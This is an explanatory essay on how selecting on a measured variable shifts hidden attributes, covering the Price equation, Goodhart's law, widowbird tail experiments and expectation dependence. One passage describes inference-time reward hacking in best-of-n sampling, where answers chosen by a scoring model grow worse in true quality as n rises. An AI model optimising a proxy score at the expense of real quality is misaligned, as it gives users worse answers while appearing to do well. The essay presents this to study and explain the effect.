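# When selecting on a measured variable shifts unmeasured attributes of a population

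## What is the difference between selecting a population and changing its members?

Selection changes the make-up of a population without changing any of its members. Breeders do this when they keep only the heaviest calves, and universities do it when they admit applicants by test score. Because the properties of individuals tend to be correlated, selecting on one usually shifts the averages of others, including some that nobody measured. Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal without meaning to.

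The philosopher Elliott Sober found a simple case in his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of perforated discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the toy makes each ball fall until it reaches holes too small for it. Balls of the same size also happen to be the same colour. In the version from Sober's 1984 book chapter, quoted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), the smallest balls are black and the next size up are pink. After shaking, the bottom level holds only black balls, although the toy sorts them only by size.

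Sober used the toy, there and in his book *The Nature of Selection* (1984), to distinguish two ideas that people conflate in ordinary speech. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) gives the biological definitions. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. The toy selects *for* smallness, and the result is a selection *of* both small balls and black balls.

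Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, as Sober reads their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, deny that the distinction applies to nature. Every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, and they hold that natural selection cannot favour the pumping over the noise because it has no mind with which to tell them apart. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, grants that two perfectly correlated traits will rise and fall together, but argues that an experiment could still separate their effects. If the noise were muffled while the heart kept pumping, or the pumping stopped while the noise continued, what happened to the animals would show which trait affected their survival. Similarly, a large ball painted black still stays at the top of the toy, which shows that size rather than colour determines its position.

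Sober concedes that we can predict how many black balls will reach the bottom from the association between size and colour alone, without considering causes. Causes become relevant when someone changes the balls' colour by painting them.

### The notation, with a worked example

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, wanted a definition of selection that would cover chemistry and commerce as well as genetics. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, describes a prospector who picks ore samples by their appearance. Gold is recognisable by its colour, but silver is hard to spot. If the two metals occur together in the ore, picking for gold also changes the silver content of the pile.

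Here, gold is the *measured variable*, X, and silver is the *hidden attribute*, Y. Suppose the prospector starts with 100 samples, 50 containing 1 unit of gold and 50 containing 3 units. The prospector keeps all the gold-rich samples and 10 of the gold-poor ones, chosen at random.

| Gold (X) | Samples with 10 units of silver | Samples with 30 units of silver | Average silver, m(x) | Samples kept | Weight, w |
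|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 14 | 10 of 50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 50 of 50 | 5/3 |

The *regression function* m(x) is the average of Y among individuals whose X equals x. The *weight* w is an individual's share of the population after selection divided by its share before. Gold-poor samples made up half of the original pile and make up a sixth of the new one, so their weight is 1/3. The weights always average 1 over the original population, because any share that some individuals gain is lost by others. Selection raised average silver from 18 units to about 20.7 (one sixth of 14 plus five sixths of 22) without adding silver to any sample.

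The same pile can illustrate four statistical terms that will recur. *Variance* measures spread and is the average of the samples' squared distances from their average. For gold it is 1, since every sample lies one unit from the average of 2, and for silver it is 96. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, in the same units as the original measurements. It is 1 for gold and about 9.8 for silver. *Covariance* measures how two variables vary together. It is the average, over all samples, of the distance from average gold times the distance from average silver, with plus and minus signs kept. Here it is 4, which is positive because samples with more gold than average tend to have more silver than average. *Correlation* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, about 0.41 in this pile. It always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units.

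Most real measurements can take more than two values. Heights and many test scores roughly follow the *normal distribution*, a symmetric, bell-shaped pattern completely determined by its average and standard deviation. About 68% of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Values farther out rapidly become rarer.

### Where the line runs

Selection differs from intervention in what happens to Y among individuals with the same X. Write p(x) for the share of the population whose measured variable equals x, and p(y | x) for the share of those individuals whose hidden attribute equals y. The share with both values is then

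p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

Selection on X alone gives everyone with the same x the same weight, w(x). Afterwards the share with both values is

p′(x, y) = w(x) · p(x) · p(y | x).

The weight changes how common each x is, from p(x) to w(x) · p(x), but leaves the distribution of Y at each x unchanged. For example, one in five gold-poor samples is rich in silver both before and after selection. The average of Y at each x, m(x), therefore stays the same too, and the new overall average of Y is the average of w(x) · m(x) over the original population. Someone who knew m(x) beforehand could have calculated this without examining any of the selected samples.

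The guarantee holds only if the selection weight depends on X and on nothing else that is associated with Y once X is fixed. Choosing at random among the gold-poor samples is safe, apart from sampling error in small groups. But the condition is easy to break in practice. A prospector who claims to select by colour may also prefer heavy lumps. If heavy lumps hold more silver than light ones of the same gold content, this preference will shift the silver content within each gold class.

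An intervention on X carries no such guarantee. Suppose a swindler dusts the 50 gold-poor samples with gold until they match the others. Average gold rises from 2 to 3, more than it rose through the honest prospector's selection, but average silver stays at 18. The regression function also changes. Samples with 3 units of gold used to average 22 units of silver, and now they average 18, because half of them are the formerly gold-poor samples. A different treatment might have added or destroyed silver. We couldn't have predicted the effect from m(x), which describes untreated samples.

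### Cutting and lengthening tails

The Swedish zoologist Malte Andersson ran the best-known experiment on this kind of question in a grassland in the Kenyan highlands. Male long-tailed widowbirds there grow tails about half a metre long, while females have short ones, and a male may have several mates nesting in his territory. Darwin had proposed that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them. Counting mates and measuring tails could not have settled the matter, because long-tailed males might also have been stronger or held better territory. Andersson therefore altered the length of the males' tails.

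In the experiment described in Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, Andersson caught nine matched groups of four territorial males and assigned the treatments at random. He cut one male's tail about six inches from the base and glued the loose feathers to a second male, lengthening his tail by about ten inches. He glued a small piece of each feather back onto the donor so that both birds went through the same operations. A third male had his tail cut and restored to its normal length, and the fourth received only a leg band. In an interview that Sridhar published as *Revisiting Andersson 1982* (2017), Andersson recalls that he first planned only the banded birds as a control, then added the males with restored tails because he worried that cutting and gluing might have an important effect of their own.

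Before the treatment, the four groups of males did not differ significantly in the number of active nests on their territories. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and males with shortened tails the fewest, with both control groups in between. Rates of display flights and territorial encounters stayed about the same, and Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, reports that males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the rest. So the longer tails themselves probably caused the extra nests, and in Sober's terms there was selection for long tails. Andersson acknowledges gaps in the evidence, since DNA tests of paternity did not yet exist and so brief an experiment could not show why females prefer long tails.

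Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the same birds to introduce traits that spread only through their association with success. They write that artificially lengthening a male's tail does not bring him more surviving descendants. Andersson did not test this directly, because he counted nests rather than surviving descendants, but his result counts against it, since the number of nests increased when he lengthened the tail. Tail length is therefore the wrong example of a trait that spreads only by association.

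A better candidate is the bird's physical condition. In *Costs of Sexual Advertising in the Lekking Jackson's Widowbird*, Staffan Andersson (1994) studied a neighbouring species and found a correlation of 0.26 between tail length and body mass relative to skeletal size across 143 males with full-grown tails. The correlation was weak, and it was obscured in a smaller group of males whose behaviour he also observed. Still, a female who chose among those 143 by tail alone would on average get a mate in slightly better condition. But glue can give a male in poor condition the tail of a male in good condition, and a female who judged him by m(x) would be wrong about him.

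Selecting for more of one attribute can also select for less of a hidden one. Pryke (2001), in *Sexual Selection of Multiple Ornaments in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, studied a South African species in which males have both a long tail and a coloured throat patch. Natural tail length strongly affected how many nests a male acquired, and the patch had no effect. But males with longer tails tended to put less pigment into the patch. Other things equal, females who choose males for their long tails and ignore colour will have mates with duller patches than the average male.

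### Three ways for an average to move

An average can shift because some individuals come to count for more or less, though none of them has changed, as with the ore. It can also shift because the individuals themselves change, as when Andersson altered the tails. Price calls this second process "property change" to distinguish it from selection, and allows for both to happen at once, since offspring can differ from their parents in number and in kind.

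The remaining possibility is that individuals enter or leave the pool. This happens among the parasitic jaegers of Fair Isle, off the north of Scotland, seabirds that come in dark, light and intermediate forms. Females prefer dark and intermediate males, which therefore breed earlier and tend to raise more young. This preference alone should eventually make the whole island population dark. According to Peter O'Donald, whose long-running study Stanford University summarises, it hasn't because selection further north favours light birds, and migrants from there keep bringing genes for light colouring to the island. The weight w cannot describe these arrivals, because calculating it would mean dividing by a newcomer's share of the old population, which was zero.

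Selection can reweight a population, alter its members and change who enters the pool, all at once. A school that starts admitting pupils by examination reweights its applicants. Some applicants cram, which alters them, and others hear about the examination and apply elsewhere, which changes the pool. A head teacher who compares this year's intake with last year's sees only the combined effect. The formula for the reweighting part is a covariance between w and Y. Changes in the pool need separate treatment because they are often responses to the selection rule.

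### Selection and Goodhart's law

Much of the writing on what measured variables miss refers to Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Later writers applied the name to almost any target that went wrong. Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts the failures into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops the scheme. In both, a *proxy* stands in for a *goal*. The proxy corresponds to X, and the goal is one possible Y, although a hidden attribute need not be something anyone wants.

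Two of the mechanisms involve only selection. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Individuals with a very high proxy tend to have both a high goal value and high noise, so their goal value is lower than the proxy suggests. Tall people are better at basketball on average, yet a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably lose to a much shorter professional. Garrabrant rates this as the most benign of the four mechanisms because the option with the highest proxy still has the highest expected goal value. But this reassurance applies only to the goal. Selection also raises the average noise, which is itself a hidden attribute.

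In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches values of the proxy where the familiar relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. Sometimes people fit too simple a rule to a limited range of cases, and sometimes the underlying process differs beyond some point, as the relation between altitude and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In both cases, selecting on the proxy alone does not change m(x). The mistake is to extrapolate m(x) from heights between 5 and 7 feet to a height of 8 feet 11 inches.

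*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller is acting on a variable that does not cause the one they care about. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering the records makes the same mistake. Garrabrant's test for this mechanism is whether the failure disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of forcing it up. The test works because selecting on X does not change the distribution of Y given X, so cases that reached a high X in the ordinary way still have the Y that usually goes with it.

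*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents who respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Aspiring professionals lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, with some doubt about its history, that the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Most of these responses alter individuals or add new ones to the pool, so an m(x) estimated before the bounty can't be used to predict what happens after it. But adversarial Goodhart doesn't always involve intervention, because Manheim and Garrabrant also count cases in which the other agent only selects, before the authority makes its choice. For example, an agency might send an employer only those high scorers who also suit the agency. The agency hasn't changed any candidates or forged any scores, but the employer can no longer rely on the m(x) of the full pool of applicants.

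## How far will an unmeasured attribute move?

When selection changes only the weights, the average of any attribute shifts by exactly the covariance between that attribute and the weight. A few lines of algebra prove this for any selection rule, whether the population is ore, calves or job applicants.

### The covariance identity

Write E[ ] for an average over the original population. After selection an individual with weight w counts w times as much as before, so the new average of Y is E[wY]. The shift is therefore

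shift in Y = E[wY] − E[Y].

Multiplying out the distances in the definition of covariance gives an equivalent form:

Cov(w, Y) = E[wY] − E[w] · E[Y].

Since the weights average 1, E[w] drops out, and the two right-hand sides are the same:

shift in Y = Cov(w, Y).

Four individuals have an average X of 2.5 and an average Y of 3. If we weight them in proportion to X, each individual's weight is their X divided by 2.5.

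| Individual | X | Y | Weight, w | w − 1 | Y − 3 | Product of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

Direct calculation gives a new average Y of (0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 1.2 × 4 + 1.6 × 5) / 4 = 3.6, a rise of 0.6. The products in the last column add up to 2.4, so their average, the covariance, is also 0.6.

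If the weight depends on X alone, the new average of Y is, as shown earlier, the average of w(X) · m(X). The old average of Y is the average of m(X), and so

shift in Y = Cov(w(X), m(X)).

In the ore pile, the weights of 1/3 and 5/3 are 2/3 below and above their mean of 1, and the class averages of 14 and 22 units of silver are 4 below and above their mean of 18. The covariance is 2/3 × 4, or about 2.7, which equals the rise in average silver from 18 to 20.7 units.

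Y can be any property we can express as a number. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, imagines a child who picks all the red balls out of a shop's bin. Colours have no natural numerical order, but we can score each ball 1 if it is red and 0 if it isn't. The average score is then the share of red balls, and the identity gives the change in that share. To follow the spread of a trait instead of its average, Mann uses each individual's squared distance from the average as Y.

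The identity also limits how far an attribute can move. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and no correlation exceeds 1, so an attribute can't shift by more than its own standard deviation times the standard deviation of the weights. As a fraction of the attribute's standard deviation, this limit depends only on the weights, so we can calculate it even for attributes that nobody measured. In the example, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so no attribute of these four individuals can move by more than 0.45 of its standard deviation. X moves by the full amount because the weights are proportional to it, while Y moves by 0.38 of its standard deviation.

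### Predicting with a straight line

People often summarise the relation between two variables by the straight line that fits best, meaning the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the *regression slope* of Y on X,

b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X),

where Var(X) is the variance of X. The slope is the difference in Y that typically goes with a difference of one unit in X. Suppose that m really is a straight line, m(x) = a + bx. The constant a is the same for everyone and adds nothing to a covariance, so Cov(w, m(X)) is b times Cov(w, X). By the identity, Cov(w, X) is the shift in X itself. This gives the rule that people use most for prediction:

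shift in Y = b × shift in X.

The only thing we need to know about the weights is how far they moved the average of X. In the ore pile, the slope is 4 units of silver per unit of gold. Average gold rose from 2 to about 2.67, so average silver should have risen by about 4 × 0.67, and it did.

For the four individuals, the covariance of X and Y is 1.5 and the variance of X is 1.25, so the slope is 1.2. Average X rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and 1.2 × 0.5 gives the correct rise of 0.6 in average Y. The rule is exact if either m(x) or w(x) is a straight line, and here w(x) is, even though the four points do not lie on a line. Otherwise the rule can be wrong. If selection keeps only C and D, average X rises by 1 and the rule predicts a rise of 1.2 in average Y, but the true rise is 1.5. With a more sharply curved m, a cutoff can even move average Y in the opposite direction to the prediction.

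A correlation alone isn't enough for this calculation. In the example, X and Y have a correlation of about 0.85. Another hidden attribute that varied in the same pattern as Y, but only a tenth as much, would have the same correlation with X, but its slope would be 0.12 and it would rise by only 0.06. The slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of Y, divided by that of X, so calculating it from the correlation also requires both standard deviations. The slope must be the one that predicts Y from X. The slope of X on Y is 0.6 here, and using it by mistake would halve the predicted shift.

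The correlation is enough if both shifts are in standard deviations. Breeders call the shift in X on this scale the *selection intensity*, i, and the straight-line rule becomes

shift in Y, in standard deviations = correlation × i.

Among Jackson's widowbirds, the correlation between tail length and body condition was 0.26. By this rule, if a female's mates had tails one standard deviation longer than average, their condition would be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Converting that into grams would require the standard deviation of condition among the males.

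### The full Price equation

The identity covers only the first of the three ways an average can change. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) uses a university course as its example outside genetics, with each student's chance of passing depending on IQ. If no student's IQ changes during the course, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who complete it. If IQs do change, the equation needs a second term.

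To derive it, let Y′ be the value of the attribute in an individual's successors. A successor may be the same student at the end of the course, or it may be an animal's offspring, in which case Y′ is their average. The new population average is E[wY′], and adding and subtracting E[wY] splits the total change in two:

change in average Y = (E[wY] − E[Y]) + E[w(Y′ − Y)] = Cov(w, Y) + E[w(Y′ − Y)].

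This is the *Price equation*, and the covariance is its selection term. The other term, usually called *transmission*, is the average change between individuals and their successors, weighted by how much each individual counts afterwards. Biologists often use w for the raw number of offspring, which need not average 1, and then divide both terms by the average of w.

Mann illustrates the selection and transmission terms with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles them all and takes the best. Choosing raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.9, so the selection term is +0.4. But the handling bruises every apple, lowering its quality by 0.05, so the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is +0.35.

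Transmission includes every change in the individuals or their successors, such as mutation, bruising, or a lesson learned during the course. Offspring also tend to resemble their parents only partly, which can cancel much of the change that selection produced.

The split between the terms depends partly on convention. Suppose the shopper had bruised only the two rejected apples, lowering each one's value by 0.06. In Price's version, the transmission term is zero because no bruised apple reached the basket, and selection accounts for the whole rise of 0.4. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes an alternative that averages the changes over all individuals equally and uses the successors' values in the covariance. In that version, transmission is −0.04 and selection is +0.44. The total is the same, but anyone who reports how much of a change "was due to selection"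 should say which version they used.

Neither term covers newcomers. Frank gives a simple form of an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which newcomers contribute their share of the new population times their average minus the old average. Suppose selection raises average Y from 3.0 to 3.6, and then outsiders with an average Y of 1 arrive and make up a fifth of the population. The total change is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 3) = 0.08, so the newcomers cancel most of the shift that selection produced.

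Alan Robertson, a geneticist in Edinburgh, published a form of the covariance term in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (Robertson, 1966), four years before Price, who thought it surprising that nobody had noticed so simple a relation earlier. Dairy farmers cull some of their cows after each period of milking, and Robertson wanted to know how a cow's longevity was related to her milk yield. According to Frank, Robertson's formula came from the standard theory of animal breeding, and the geneticist C. C. Li had also published an equation for gene frequencies identical to Price's.

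Price's contribution was more general. In a second paper, published in 1972, he applied the equation to populations divided into groups. If each "individual" is itself a group, the change within it is the sum of its own selection and transmission terms, and one can repeat this split at as many levels as there are. Price wrote in the 1970 paper that recognising the covariance brings no advantage for numerical work but helps a great deal in reasoning about evolution. For example, a biologist with a hypothesis about why a trait spread can picture a graph of the number of offspring against the gene in question and ask whether the line through the points would slope.

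### Several measured variables at once

Selection often depends on more than one variable. A buyer of calves may look at both weight and height, and heavy calves tend to be tall. The covariance between height and the buyer's choices then mixes a preference for height with a side effect of the preference for weight. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed biologists how to separate the two by *multiple regression*, which fits an equation of the form

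w = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e.

The coefficient b₁ is the difference in weight w that goes with one unit of X₁ among individuals with the same X₂. Biologists call such coefficients *selection gradients*. The remainder e is whatever the two variables leave unexplained, and the fitting method ensures that it is uncorrelated with both. Putting this equation into the covariance identity gives

shift in X₁ = b₁ · Var(X₁) + b₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂).

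The first part is the effect of *direct* selection on X₁. The second is the *indirect* effect of selection on X₂, which shifts X₁ because the two are correlated.

Female red-collared widowbirds favour long tails and ignore the throat patch, and long-tailed males have less pigment in the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation between tail length and pigment is −0.5 and that each standard deviation of tail length raises a male's weight w by 0.4. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, average tail length rises by 0.4, all through direct selection. Average pigment changes by 0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, all through indirect selection.

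Lande and Arnold applied the method to stink bugs and to house sparrows in severe weather. Many field studies followed, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits their paper with starting a "cottage industry". Peter and Rosemary Grant estimated gradients for Galápagos finches during a drought in 1977 and found 0.43 for bill depth, 0.23 for body weight and −0.17 for bill length. The negative figure means that among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills did better.

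But the method can separate only the variables that someone has measured. Suppose that a researcher recorded the widowbirds' throat patches and not their tails. A regression of w on pigment alone would give a gradient of −0.2, and the researcher might conclude that females prefer dull males. The error follows a general formula, which van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, derives for genes:

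fitted coefficient of X₁ = b₁ + b₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁),

where X₂ is the variable left out. For the birds, that is 0 + 0.4 × (−0.5). A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Biologists have known about this weakness for decades. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, warned that unmeasured influences on fitness can seriously complicate interpretation, as can measured variables so closely correlated that they rarely vary separately. Walker (2014), in *The Effect of Unmeasured Confounders*, simulated the problem by treating only some of the relevant traits as measured and comparing the estimated effects with the true ones. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off. The covariance between a trait and fitness includes the effects of selection on every correlated trait, measured or not, but cannot separate them,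 whereas selection gradients can separate direct from indirect effects, but only among the traits in the regression. Malte Andersson's experiment avoided the problem by assigning tail lengths at random.

A missing variable may do no harm to a forecast of the hidden attribute itself. If the weights depend only on X, then Cov(w(X), m(X)) is correct whatever the causes behind m. The trouble comes when selection also responds to something outside the regression. The shift in Y is then

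b₁ · Cov(X₁, Y) + b₂ · Cov(X₂, Y) + Cov(e, Y),

and the last term is unknown unless someone has measured Y. In Robertson's model of the dairy herd, milk yield is only one component of the score by which farmers cull. If they also get rid of sickly cows, health is part of e. A forecast based on yield alone would then be wrong for any attribute that goes with health among cows of equal yield.

### The dispute over what the equation explains

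Everyone accepts the algebra, but biologists and economists have argued for years about how useful the equation is. Frank quotes the critics Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who say answers seem to pop out of it like rabbits from a magician's hat. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent, which is true but doesn't help a team win.

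Van Veelen's more recent paper makes the objection precise. An *identity* is an equation that holds for any numbers, and there are infinitely many. Van Veelen divides and multiplies the covariance by Planck's constant and by the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest. The result is as exact and as general as Price's equation. It matters whether an identity's terms mean anything, and that depends on how the data arose.

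In one of van Veelen's examples, each individual carries a dose p of some genes, equal to 0, ½ or 1, and its expected number of offspring is 2p². One can still write the change in the average dose as a regression slope times a variance, but the slope is 1 in a population with doses of only 0 and ½, and 3 in a population with doses of only ½ and 1. Interpreting the slope as "the effect of the genes" would therefore give a different effect in each population, even though the genes work the same way in both. Van Veelen derives a family of similar identities, one for each statistical model, and argues that only the one that matches the process behind the data should be interpreted.

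Chance causes a further difficulty in small populations. Suppose there are two parents. The one without a certain gene has 0 or 2 offspring with equal probability, and the one with the gene has 1 or 3. The equation holds in each of the four possible outcomes, and the frequency of the gene rises by 0.23 on average across them. But putting the expected values of the terms into the equation gives only 0.17, which is correct for a very large population, where chance averages out.

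Frank called the equation a mathematical tautology as early as 1995, and agrees that it solves no problem that other methods cannot solve. But Frank argues that restating a quantity can still be useful. Writing selection as a covariance isolates what matters about it, since selection moves the average equally far in any two processes with the same Cov(w, Y), however different they are otherwise. In Frank's view, critics blame the equation for assumptions that people add when they apply it.

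Van Veelen's demand for a model matters most when forecasting hidden attributes. Computing Cov(w, Y) after the fact requires everyone's Y, and anyone who has that already knows the shift. A forecast needs an m(x) estimated in advance and a reason to believe that selection will depend on X alone, and the identity supplies neither. If the estimate or that belief is wrong, the forecast will fail even though the identity still holds.

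Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, has since extended the partition to computer algorithms that learn by adjusting numbers called parameters. Each step of learning takes the form

change in parameters = M f + b + ξ.

The *force* f is how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The *metric* M converts this force into movement. In a population, M is the table of variances and covariances among the parameters, so M f is the many-variable version of Lande and Arnold's formula. The *bias* b covers changes that do not come from reweighting, such as the momentum some algorithms carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank fits natural selection, Newton's method and the usual ways of training neural networks into this scheme. Researchers have begun to test the Price equation on language models.

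Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, so van Veelen's objection still applies. One has to work out M, f and b for each algorithm before the formula predicts anything. The law also covers algorithms that adjust a single network. These have no population of variants to reweight, and M is then a measure of curvature instead of a covariance. Their learning step alters an individual, which makes it an intervention rather than selection.

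### Why each round needs a new covariance

Suppose selection on the four individuals continues, with each round again weighting everyone in proportion to X. The first round raised average Y by 0.6. The next three rounds can't all raise it by as much, because the average would then reach 5.4, and nobody has a Y above 5. The table shows how the average actually changes.

| Round | Average X before | Variance of X before | Slope of Y on X before | Shift in Y | Average Y after |
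|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.69 | 1.52 | 0.31 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 3.54 | 0.47 | 1.53 | 0.20 | 4.58 |

The shift gets smaller mainly because less variation in X remains for the next round of selection to act on as D takes over the population. Meanwhile, the slope rises from 1.20 to 1.53 because the four points do not lie on a straight line and C and D come to count for more in the fit.

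Van Veelen warns against confusing two problems. The first is that the slope changes with the make-up of the population, which is a symptom of fitting the wrong model. If m were truly a straight line, the slope would have stayed at 1.20. The second is that each round of calculation needs a new variance or covariance. This would be true even with the right model, because the Price equation uses covariances but yields only an average. Biologists call a description *dynamically sufficient* if it contains enough information to calculate the next round from the last. Frank and van Veelen agree that sufficiency is a property of the assumptions one adds, not of the Price equation.

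Unless the distribution has a special shape that allows a shortcut, applying the equation to the covariance itself requires more information about the original population with each round. The covariance after the first round depends on averages of three-way products such as w · X · Y in that population, the covariance after the second depends on four-way products, and so on without end. This problem does not arise in the table, which uses all four individuals and not just their averages. Someone who knows m(x), the selection rule and how common each x is at the start can calculate every later round in the same way, provided that nobody changes, enters or leaves.

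## When does a positive correlation point the wrong way?

If the weight rises linearly with X, a positive correlation between X and Y guarantees that average Y will rise. Other rules that give more weight to higher X can lower average Y despite the positive correlation. Suppose a grower has equal numbers of short, medium and tall seedlings and scores their heights as X = 0, 1 and 2. Short plants will bear no fruit, medium plants three fruits each, and tall plants one each, because they tend to fall over. The average is 1.33 fruits per plant. The covariance between height and fruit is 1/3, so taller plants bear more fruit on the whole.

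| Plants kept | Average height | Average fruit | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Medium and tall | 1.5 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Tall only | 2 | 1 | 1.83 |

The forecasts use the regression slope, which is half a fruit per unit of height. When the grower keeps the top two thirds of the plants, the forecast is too low but in the right direction. When the grower keeps only the top third, the forecast is a rise of half a fruit, but the average actually falls below that of the unselected plants.

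A grower with a large stock might instead pick a few plants at random and keep the tallest, breaking ties by chance. If the grower picks two, the plant kept bears 1.56 fruits on average. If the grower picks five, the plant kept is tall 87% of the time and bears 1.25 fruits on average, fewer than the average for a plant picked at random.

Developers use the same procedure on language models and call it best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. As n increases, the winning answer's score keeps rising, but Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe a common pattern in which the answer's true quality rises and then falls. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated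 what the item is worth. Their method for finding the n at which true quality peaks requires a set of answers whose score and true quality are both known. The grower would likewise need to know m(x) to find the best cutoff.

### A condition that covers every cutoff

Call a selection rule *increasing* if individuals with higher X never get less weight than individuals with lower X. Cutoffs, best-of-n and weighting in proportion to X are all increasing rules. Every increasing rule raises the average of Y, or leaves it unchanged, if and only if

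E[Y | X > t] ≥ E[Y] for every cutoff t.

The left-hand side is the average of Y among individuals whose X is above t. Wright (1987), in *Expectation dependence of random variables, with an application in portfolio theory*, named this condition *positive expectation dependence*. The condition fails for the seedlings at t = 1, because plants taller than 1 average one fruit while the population averages 1.33.

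The "only if" direction holds because a cutoff is itself an increasing rule, so if some cutoff lowers average Y, not every increasing rule raises it.

For the other half, write 1{X > t} for a score of 1 if an individual's X is above t and 0 if it isn't. The definition of covariance gives

Cov(Y, 1{X > t}) = P(X > t) · (E[Y | X > t] − E[Y]),

where P(X > t) is the share of individuals above the cutoff. Positive expectation dependence therefore means that none of these cutoff covariances is negative, as Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Testing for positive expectation dependence*, also show.

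The remaining step is to build the selection rule out of cutoffs. Suppose the grower gives short, medium and tall plants weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Every plant gets 0.5, medium and tall plants get another 0.5, and tall plants get 0.5 more on top of that:

w(X) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 1{X > 0} + 0.5 · 1{X > 1}.

The shift in Y is the covariance between Y and the weight, and the constant adds nothing to it, so

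shift in Y = 0.5 · Cov(Y, 1{X > 0}) + 0.5 · Cov(Y, 1{X > 1}) = 0.5 · 4/9 − 0.5 · 1/9 = 1/6.

We can break up any increasing rule in this way. Each upward step in the weight contributes the size of the step times the covariance at that cutoff. The steps are never negative, so if the cutoff covariances aren't negative either, average Y can't fall. When X varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which appears in Egozcue, Fuentes García and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting Grüss's inequality*, as

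Cov(Y, w(X)) = ∫ Cov(Y, 1{X > t}) dw(t).

The same formula explains why a correlation can mislead. If we use X itself as the weight, every step is 1, and the ordinary covariance is the sum of the cutoff covariances. For the seedlings this is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, which is positive because the lenient cutoff contributes more than the strict one takes away. But a grower can still lower the average by making the top step large enough. Weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6 leave the average unchanged at 1.33 fruits, and weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 7 lower it to 1.30.

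Economists needed such a condition because they often know that a weighting is increasing or decreasing but not its shape. For example, an extra dollar is worth less to most investors the richer they are, but how much less varies between investors. Hildreth and Tesfatsion (1977), in *A Note on Dependence between a Venture and a Current Prospect*, looked for circumstances in which one random variable is positively correlated with every decreasing function of another, and used them to work out how much of an uncertain venture to take on. Kowalczyk and Pleszczynska (1977), in *Monotonic Dependence Functions of Bivariate Distributions*, proposed measuring dependence by the average of one variable when the other exceeds each of its quantiles. Egozcue and colleagues credit them with the condition that Wright named ten years later.

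Anyone who has data on both X and Y can check the condition. Zhu and colleagues compute the covariance at every cutoff in a sample, take the worst one, and use simulation to judge whether chance could explain it. Their test wrongly rejects the condition about 5% of the time when X and Y are unrelated. In simulated data with a true correlation of about −0.2, it detected the violation in 48% of samples of 100 and 74% of samples of 200. In those simulations Y was below average at every cutoff. A violation like the seedlings', which appears only among the individuals with the highest X, would often be harder to detect because a sample contains few such individuals. Because the test's null hypothesis is that the condition holds, passing it in a small sample is only weak evidence for the condition.
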